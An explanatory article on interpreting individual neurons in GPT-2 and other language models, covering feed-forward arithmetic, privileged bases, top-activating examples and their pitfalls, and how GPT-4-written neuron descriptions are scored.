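# Interpreting single neurons in GPT-2 from their activations, and the limits of analysis after training

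## What a neuron in GPT-2 computes

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019, is a language model. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It contains tens or hundreds of thousands of small arithmetical units called neurons, and researchers can say in plain words what some of them do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous word or word fragment contains a comma, and another that lowers the probability of years, meaning any whole number between 1700 and 2050. Nobody has found such a simple description for most of GPT-2's neurons, and researchers disagree about whether this is because of the neurons themselves or the methods for studying them.

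Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

GPT-2 comes in four sizes. OpenAI published the smallest in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, with its code and weights (the numbers set during training). It had held the full model back for fear that people would use it to generate fake news, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

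| Version | Parameters | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

All four GPT-2 models are tiny compared with the models of 2026, and nobody studies them for their abilities. They became the standard test case because anyone can download the weights, run the small version on an ordinary computer, change any number inside it and run it again. Researchers have also retrained the two smaller sizes from scratch. Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of each, trained from different random starting points, which makes it possible to check whether a given neuron is an accident of one training run.

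### One token through a feed-forward layer

GPT-2 first turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the small version. The vector then passes through the layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately and contains the neurons.

The attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add their outputs to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and a final step converts them into probabilities.

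The feed-forward part computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

where x is a rescaled copy of the residual stream at one token. It looks like a statement about a whole layer, but it comes apart neatly into neurons. The matrix W_in has one row per neuron, and that row is the neuron's input weights. Multiplying the row with x, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a single number, which is large when x points in much the same direction as the row. The neuron's own entry in b_in, its bias, shifts that number up or down. The result is the pre-activation. The function σ then turns it into the activation, the one number the neuron outputs at this token. Finally the neuron's column of W_out, its output weights, gets multiplied by the activation and added to the stream.

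Each neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, a bias and 768 output weights, for a total of 1,537 parameters. The model's 36,864 neurons together have about 57 million parameters, a little under half of its total.

In GPT-2 the function σ is GELU, defined as σ(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. A pre-activation of 2 gives 2 × 0.977, or about 1.95, and a pre-activation of −1 gives −1 × 0.159, or about −0.16. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged, and large negative ones come out close to zero. In between, the function dips to a minimum of about −0.17.

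A made-up neuron in a residual stream three numbers wide has input weights (0.5, −1, 0.75), bias −0.5 and output weights (0.2, 0, −0.4). At one token, the input x is (1, −0.5, 2). The products of the inputs and weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2.5, and adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 2. The activation is 1.95, so the neuron adds 1.95 × (0.2, 0, −0.4), about (0.39, 0, −0.78), to the residual stream. At the next token, x is (0.5, 1.5, 1). The products are 0.25, −1.5 and 0.75, the pre-activation is −1, and the neuron adds only (−0.03, 0, 0.06).

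The neuron's output vector is the same for both tokens, and only the amount added changes. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, can describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector. With GELU, a GPT-2 neuron can add a large positive multiple of its output vector to the stream, but only a small negative one. Liu (2026) points out in *Rethinking Activation Functions* that several other common functions share this bias towards positive outputs. The neuron still makes a small contribution at the second token, although people call it "off" for convenience. A layer has thousands of neurons, and their small contributions can add up to a large one.

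### Why single neurons and not other directions

The activations of one layer at one token form a vector of 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 small, and each neuron is one axis of that space. The space has infinitely many other directions, such as half of one neuron plus half of another, so it isn't obvious why anyone should look along the axes.

In a network without the nonlinearity σ, there would be no reason to interpret single neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider two matrices applied one after the other, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we rotate the middle vector W₁x by any rotation O and have the second matrix undo the rotation, we get W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals f(x) for every input. But each neuron in the middle now responds to something quite different, so what a single neuron responds to in such a network is arbitrary.

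GELU acts on each neuron's pre-activation separately, which breaks the rotational symmetry. Without GELU, rotating the pre-activations and then rotating them back would change nothing. With GELU, two neurons with pre-activations 2 and −1 have activations 1.95 and −0.16. If the pair is first rotated by a right angle, to 1 and 2, GELU gives 0.84 and 1.95, and rotating back gives 1.95 and −0.84. The second number is about five times as large in magnitude as it was without the rotation.

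*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes like these a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes the network more likely to align its concepts with them. The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries, so in theory its axes should have no special meaning. In practice they are somewhat special too, and Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

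Brown and colleagues tested how much the axes matter in a trained network. They took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to each later layer in turn. Even with retraining, accuracy fell about as far as it did when the frozen layers held random, untrained weights, although the first few layers tolerated rotation better than the later ones. The experiment used a small image network, not GPT-2, and it shows that the axes matter to the network's performance, not that they mean anything to a human reader.

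Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison for language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for circuits, meaning small sets of units that suffice for a given behavior, in this case making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the same layer's output, where W_out has mixed the neurons together. They hypothesize that this is because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not, and it is hard to think of a simpler explanation.

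Even when a network has a reason to line up concepts with the axes, other pressures can outweigh it. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic. One hypothesis about where polysemantic neurons come from is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity, the observation it is meant to explain. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition can also occur where there are no privileged axes, and so no neurons in their sense.

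Superposition led researchers to look for concepts beyond single neurons, mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, hosts one for GPT-2 small that has 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 numbers, or 32 features per number. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are part of the autoencoder, which only approximates the original model's activations.

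### Gated neurons in newer models

Most of the 2026 evidence that neurons are readable after all comes from models whose neurons work differently from GPT-2's. Gated layers have largely replaced ReLU (an older function that sets negative numbers to zero) and GELU, according to *Prox* (2026), and the most common kind, SwiGLU, is used in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral.

A SwiGLU neuron has two vectors on its input side, a gate vector and an input vector. Its activation is a product:

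activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a curve much like GELU, with a dip that reaches about −0.28. If the gate's number is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76. Multiplying that by a second factor of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3. If the second factor is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream as strongly as it added it in the first case. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, treat this ability to activate with either sign as the first property to understand about such neurons. They also warn against treating Swish as if it cut off everything below zero. For example, Swish turns a gate number of −1 into about −0.27, and multiplying that by a second factor of −3 gives an activation of about 0.8.

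Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Collecting only the texts with the highest activations would miss these large negative values. For this reason, some newer work counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate things to explain. A GPT-2 neuron's activation can grow large on only one side, so a percentage of readable poles in Qwen doesn't carry over to GPT-2 neurons without further argument.

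The formula also doesn't settle whether gated or ungated neurons should be easier to describe. A gated neuron can combine two conditions, which can pick out a narrower set of texts than one condition can. Gerstner and Schütze imagine one whose gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb and whose input vector responds to the word "review". But a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron may do something different in each case.

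### Three questions about one neuron

The weights in these formulas are public and the arithmetic is simple, but we still lack a description in words of what the neuron does. The question "what is this neuron for?" combines three questions that need different evidence.

One part of describing a neuron is identifying which texts make its activation large. In principle, the neuron's input weights determine this, but they apply to the residual stream, which in a middle layer already contains the output of every earlier layer. We can therefore learn little about those texts from reading the 768 weights. The practical method is to run a lot of text through the model and record the neuron's activations.

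A neuron can also be described by what it does, meaning how the model's output would differ without it. This depends on the neuron's output weights and on how later layers process the vector they add. The formula doesn't tie a neuron's output weights to its input weights, so what activates a neuron and what it does can differ widely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that raises the token "John" both in a prompt about password cracking, where the answer is the tool John the Ripper, and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so through negative activations, which subtract its output vector. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

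The remaining question is why training produced a neuron with these weights. Most work on GPT-2's neurons is post-hoc analysis, which studies a finished network without using information about its training. More than one training history could have produced the same weights. Cammarata's informal October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably conclude that it detects a letter pattern and an unrelated phrase, and call it polysemantic. Anyone who had watched it develop would see how the two are related, but a single example doesn't show how many of GPT-2's puzzling neurons have a similar history.

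## Reading a neuron from the texts that activate it most

Researchers who record a GPT-2 neuron's activations on a lot of text usually read only the passages where the activation is highest, which they call the neuron's top-activating examples. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a collection of texts and cut it into passages of at most 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can process at once.
2. Run every passage through the model and record the neuron's activation at each token.
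3. Rank the passages by the highest activation anywhere in each one.
4. Read the top ten or twenty-five, with the activation marked at each token.
5. Look for something the passages share around their peaks, and put it into words.

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so a high activation at a token must be caused by that token or earlier ones. This is why the marks in step 4 matter. The top passages for the comma neuron described earlier might be about football, tax law and knitting, and a reader would see nothing in common between them without the marks, which show that the activation peaks right after commas.

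Storing every activation is a practical problem. Even on a modest collection of ten million tokens, the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small produce about 370 billion activations. Programs therefore often keep only a running list of each neuron's highest values, so researchers can't go back and examine the middling ones.

### From a sentiment unit to counting tokens

The best-known early example of a readable unit came from a different method. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network is an older design that processes text in sequence and keeps updating a fixed-length list of numbers. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked how favorable the review had been so far. A single cutoff on that unit sorted film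 reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%.

Radford and colleagues found the unit by checking which units a sentiment classifier relied on. They started from a concept and had labeled reviews, so they could check weak activations as well as strong ones. Someone who reads top-activating examples starts from a neuron without knowing the concept in advance, and usually has no labels.

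In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied the ranking procedure to a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. Their model had 16 layers and was trained on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They think of each neuron as a memory entry. Its input weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights are the value the model retrieves when the key matches. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. The prefixes of "The dog barked" are "The", "The dog" and "The dog barked".

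Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 beginnings that activated each neuron most. They looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, described them, and labeled each one as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic). They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the beginnings fitted some pattern. One neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

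Geva and colleagues also ran a check that needs no annotators. For each of 1,600 neurons, they deleted one token from each of its top 50 examples. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect of the last token was weaker in the upper layers. This would happen if lower neurons mostly detected the current word and upper ones depended on wider context.

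Finding a pattern for every neuron is less impressive than it sounds. Neurons had an average of 3.6 patterns each rather than a single concept, three matching texts out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, and only one student labeled each neuron. Geva and colleagues judged that three matching texts were unlikely to occur by chance, but they didn't test this by having the students also label randomly drawn texts.

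In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted activations instead of having a person read the texts that activate each neuron. They studied Meta's OPT models, which like GPT-2 predict the next token, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and they recorded only whether each neuron was off (zero) or on (positive).

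They call a neuron a token detector if at least 95% of its activations come from a group of one to five tokens and it is on at least 95% of the times that each of those tokens occurs. Top-activating examples can only provide evidence about the first condition. If all 25 top passages peak at "weather", the reader still doesn't know how often "weather" occurs while the neuron is off. By this definition the largest model has 5,351 token detectors, and most of them cover variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". For more than 80% of the detectors, the output weights point away from the detected token, so the neuron removes information about the token that activated it.

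Many other neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% were dead. As Voita and colleagues acknowledge, such a neuron might respond to something too rare to appear in their data. For example, a neuron that fires on average once in seven million tokens has about a 6% chance of never firing in 20 million, but would fire about 26,000 times in the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training text. In GPT-2, researchers have to choose a cutoff for calling a neuron dead, because GELU rarely outputs an exact zero.

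Some OPT neurons respond to where a token stands and hardly at all to what the text is about. Voita and colleagues found them with a measure called mutual information:

I = (1/T) · Σ [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

The sum runs over the T = 2,048 positions in a passage. f_p is the share of passages in which the neuron is on at position p, and f is its share over all positions. If the neuron is on equally often at every position, I is zero. If it is always on in the first half of a passage and always off in the second, I is log 2, about 0.69. A neuron counted as positional if I was above 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons are each on in ranges of positions that repeat at regular intervals. These ranges are shifted from one neuron to the next, so together the ten neurons cover the whole passage.

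The top passages for a positional neuron would have only the position number in common, and a display of passages normally leaves that out. A reader asked to find a pattern might well find a spurious one.

### The same unit in four text collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the ranking procedure on four text collections and compared the results. The collections were 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences and 198,085 sentences from novels.

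BERT, a language model from Google, fills in missing words using the text on both sides, unlike an autoregressive model such as GPT-2, which predicts the next token from earlier ones. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces at a marker placed before each sentence. They are not neurons in the sense used for GPT-2, where the closest equivalent would be the entries of the residual stream.

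For one of these units, number 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, which suggests that the unit responds to song titles. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages began with dates and reported historical events. In its top sentences from the novels, people took things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looks convincing on its own, but someone who had seen only one would not have guessed the others.

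To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen unit, some contained those with the highest values along a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 units), and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

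| Ten sentences per set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for one unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The sample is small, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large for the annotators to have imagined most of the patterns. However, the patterns didn't carry over from one collection to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections.

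In the bottom row, annotators found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, counting each annotator's verdict separately. Geva and colleagues had one annotator per neuron in the earlier Wikipedia study, so some of the patterns they report could be due to chance, although chance alone would hardly produce a pattern for all 160 neurons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the whole field needs more comparisons with random controls. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. They point out that several popular methods for interpreting neural networks also give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

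Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the shifting patterns mainly to how the sentences are arranged in BERT's 768-dimensional space. Each collection occupies a region distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which collection it came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbors and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents that theme. In another collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction have a different theme.

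A few outlying sentences added to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of all the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. But removing the outliers didn't eliminate the illusion.

The units did carry some stable information, but it became visible only when Bolukbasi and colleagues used the whole range of activations. They sorted the sentences into fifths by a unit's activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of unit and token. It was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but by chance alone the figure would be far below one in a million.

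These findings may only partly carry over to GPT-2's neurons. In BERT, random directions did as well as individual units, which is not surprising for a vector without a privileged basis. GPT-2's neurons do have a privileged basis, so they could well be more consistent than random directions. Some neurons in GPT-type models clearly behave the same way across collections of text. For example, the strongest positional neurons in OPT kept their pattern on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. But for any neuron in any model, the top-activating examples can only come from the texts that somebody chose to run.

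*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small whose activation depends on whether the surrounding text is in Commonwealth or American English. A reader who saw only passages from American newspapers would miss this contrast and have to name something else that the top passages shared. The paper's method relies much less on the choice of texts. It uses the model's weights and a single sample text to estimate the sum that several parts of the attention layer compute from the preceding words. This can identify a neuron's role even if the neuron is never active on the sample. The method works for the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text.

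The dependence on data came up again in November 2026, after Cammarata and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire had argued that neurons in newer models are mostly readable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire had used. The point of interpreting a model, on this view, is to explain and predict behavior that nobody expected, so a description of a neuron should hold up on unusual texts as well as ordinary ones. The post suggests several kinds to try:

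- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, such as "solidgoldmagikarp", that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers have given special weight in training
- attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules

It also proposes a simple test, which is whether the explanation tells us more about the model's behavior than reading the prompt would.

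The post has no measurements, so its evidence doesn't fully support its title. The BERT study supports the claim that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the texts, but it doesn't show that neurons become harder to describe on strange texts. Some might become easier to describe if random words remove the themes that ordinary sentences share. One of Goodfire's own results does suggest that a large collection can miss part of a neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of neurons to write texts that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

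### What lies below the top of the range

Even with a better collection of texts, the ranking leaves out most of a neuron's activations. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text, so the average neuron was active on at least one text in ten. In a collection of that size, this amounts to millions of texts, of which the annotators saw 25.

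An invented neuron makes it easier to see what can go wrong. Suppose we run a million tokens through GPT-2 small, and the neuron's activation is close to zero everywhere except in three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Tokens | Average activation | Total activation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 7% |
| Recipes | 20,000 | 1.5 | 30,000 | 71% |
| Contracts | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 21% |

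The 20 passages that activate the neuron most all come from chess games, and their activations peak at about 8. These 20 peaks add up to 160, or 0.4% of the neuron's total activation, and chess as a whole accounts for only 7%. Anyone who reads only the top passages will call this a chess neuron, a label that fits all 20 but doesn't explain the other 93% of the activation.

A second reader might instead draw 20 tokens at random, with each token's chance proportional to its activation. On average, the sample would have one or two tokens from chess games, about 14 from recipes and four from contracts. This reader might notice that all three kinds of text go through steps in a fixed order, and that chess games are the clearest example. If there were no such link, the reader would call the neuron polysemantic. Either description would be better than "chess", which leaves out the recipes and contracts.

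The interpretation of this invented neuron also depends on the dataset. If the collection contained no chess games, the top 20 passages would probably all be recipes, and the neuron would look like a cooking neuron even though the model hadn't changed. Something similar probably happened in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten examples from one collection activated the unit less than any of the ten from the other, so none of them would have made the top ten of the combined collection.

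Total activation doesn't measure importance, however, because a large contribution may affect later layers when a small one doesn't. If a neuron's effect grew with the square of its activation, chess would account for 25% of our invented neuron's effect, not 7%. Finding out how much the weaker activations matter requires measuring their effects.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the size of the changes, starting with the highest activation. The top 15 images, as many as one popular method uses, accounted for 0.26% of the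 average neuron's effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, the top 1,000 for 10%, and the top half for 77%.

An image in the top 100 therefore mattered about seven or eight times as much as an average one, but there were so few of them that nearly all of the effect came from other images. The measure favours this result because it ignores whether a change is for better or worse, so thousands of tiny changes count in full even if they would cancel out. The percentages also come from photographs rather than text, so they can't simply be applied to GPT-2.

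A neuron's moderate activations can also come from a different subject than its strongest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to animals that look like dogs. Another responds to birds at every level, but to different kinds of birds at different levels. Looking only at the top-activating examples would give a fair but slightly narrow idea of the bird neuron, and would not reveal the first neuron's response to doglike animals.

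Oikarinen and Weng propose to describe each neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. With invented numbers, the snow neuron might get

activation ≈ 4 · P(snow) + 1.5 · P(dog)

where P(snow) is the probability that a picture contains snow. A ski slope with P(snow) = 0.9 and no dog gives a predicted activation of 3.6. A dog on a carpet, with P(dog) = 0.9 and no snow, gives 1.35.

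Oikarinen and Weng get the probabilities from either existing labels or a second model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. A regression over a large set of images, including those that activate the neuron only weakly, first narrows a long list of candidate concepts. The method then adds concepts one at a time and stops at ten, or earlier if another one hardly improves the prediction. It holds back some of the images to test the result. These explanations scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods on how well the predicted activations can replace the real ones inside the network.

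A linear explanation adds up the effects of separate concepts, so it can't represent a neuron that responds to dogs only when there is snow. It also doesn't explain why snow and dogs should go together. To use the idea on GPT-2, a researcher would also need probabilities for concepts at every token, including concepts like "the previous word contains a comma". But even a rough linear explanation makes predictions across the neuron's whole range of activations, unlike a short label taken from the top 20 passages.

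Tigges and colleagues found evidence that strong activations matter most in Qwen. This may be less true of a model as small as GPT-2. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons a model must keep at each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, that share rose from 21.5% in the largest model to 37.9% in the smallest. Strong activations also extend well beyond the top of a ranked list. In Qwen they included the top 3% of a neuron's activations, which would be 300,000 on ten million tokens, so a reader who stops after 20 passages has seen almost none of them.

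## Descriptions written and scored by a language model

Reading top-activating examples by hand is too slow for a whole model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an expert annotator spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that pace, the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take one person about nine years of full-time work.

In May 2023 a team at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and then had it use each description to predict what the neuron would do. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, later of Goodfire. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, restate the method, which has four steps:

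1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of GPT-2's training text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. Each token appears next to its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. In a new prompt, give GPT-4 only the description and some other excerpts, and have it predict the activation at each token.
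4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Researchers call GPT-4 the explainer in step 2 and the simulator in step 3. The correlation from step 4 is the simulation score. The rescaling turns negative activations into 0, which loses little information in GPT-2 but would discard half of a gated neuron's range.

### How the score works

As the simulator, GPT-4 assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. A comment in OpenAI's scoring code (*neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*) gives the example of 10% for 0, 70% for 1 and 20% for 2, which makes the prediction 1.1.

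With sᵢ for the predicted activation at token i, aᵢ for the real one, and s̄ and ā for their averages over all the tokens, the score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

score = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Suppose an invented neuron has the activations below on a six-token text, and two candidate descriptions lead the simulator to different predictions:

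| | My | sister | and | her | uncle | argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Predicted from "family members" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words about people" | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and the predictions from "family members" average 3. At "sister", the real activation is 4 above its average and the prediction is 5 above its average, which adds 20 to the numerator. The six tokens together add 50. The squared differences from the average sum to 92 for the predictions and 32 for the real activations, so the score is 50 / √(92 × 32), or 0.92. A correlation ignores the overall scale, so it doesn't matter that the predictions are too high at "uncle" in absolute terms. "Words about people" still scores 0.77, although it is wrong about "My" and far too high for "her".

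Suppose the neuron also responds to harbors. On "The ferry left from the pier", its activation is 6 at "ferry" and "pier" and 0 elsewhere, but the predictions based on the description "family members" are all 0. A correlation for this text alone would be undefined, since the predictions don't vary. OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all the excerpts before calculating the score, and over the twelve tokens the score falls from 0.92 to 0.51. A good description of half of what a neuron does can therefore get a middling score.

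A description's score depends on the choice of excerpts as well as the formula. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which adopted the method, explains that random excerpts alone would usually miss a rare pattern, because ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens. For example, a neuron that fires once in 10,000 tokens has about a 6% chance of firing anywhere in a random sample of that size.

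The mixture also makes the score depend heavily on the neuron's highest activations. The invented neuron described earlier peaks on chess games but gets most of its activation from recipes and contracts. These make up only 2.9% of the text, so the five random excerpts would include neither about 86% of the time, and the description "chess" would then get a high score.

### The scores for GPT-2 XL

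Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly. The average score was 0.151, which Choi and colleagues quote from the original paper. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 2% at the average score.

The three reported counts of well-described neurons are consistent, but they don't all use the same cutoff. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number above that cutoff at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, so OpenAI's wording was cautious. The largest count, 5,203 neurons or 1.7%, includes every neuron whose description captures more than half of the variation. This requires a score of only about 0.71, while a score of 0.8 means capturing 64%. The 1.7% figure is easy to confuse with the count of 1,700 neurons, but it represents about three times as many.

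The high-scoring neurons are not a fair sample of the model. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI considered most of the neurons that scored above 0.8 "not very interesting". A neuron that responds to one particular word easily gets a high score, because the word appears in the text given to both the explainer and the simulator.

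To find more interesting neurons, Bills and colleagues compared the descriptions with a lookup table. The table predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone, using the neuron's average activation on that token. If the description predicts better than the table, the neuron must depend on context. This way they found neurons for similes, among others. They also found a neuron that fires when a text breaks a pattern.

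The neurons, the explainer and the simulator all seem to contribute to the low average. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, note that the simulator also fell short of human performance. But an experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests that the neurons account for much of the problem. They started from random directions in the activation space of layer 10 and alternated two steps. GPT-4 described each direction and predicted its activations, and then an optimizer adjusted the direction to match those predictions better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of that layer.

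So GPT-4 could describe and simulate activations well when they followed a simple pattern. The comparison slightly favors the directions, though, because the optimizer could adjust a direction to fit its description, while a neuron's weights were fixed before anyone tried to describe it.

### What raised the scores

OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, then rewrote the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. This might help with a neuron like the one Leo Gao discovered, which responds to "don't stop". The research group EleutherAI points out that a simulator given only the description "stop" can mark the word everywhere and still get a high correlation, because few excerpts contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't". A deliberately written counterexample such as "Stop the car" would expose the mistake.

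The average score also rose slowly as the explainer model became more capable. Changing the subject model's activation function raised it too. Scores were much lower for larger subject models, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

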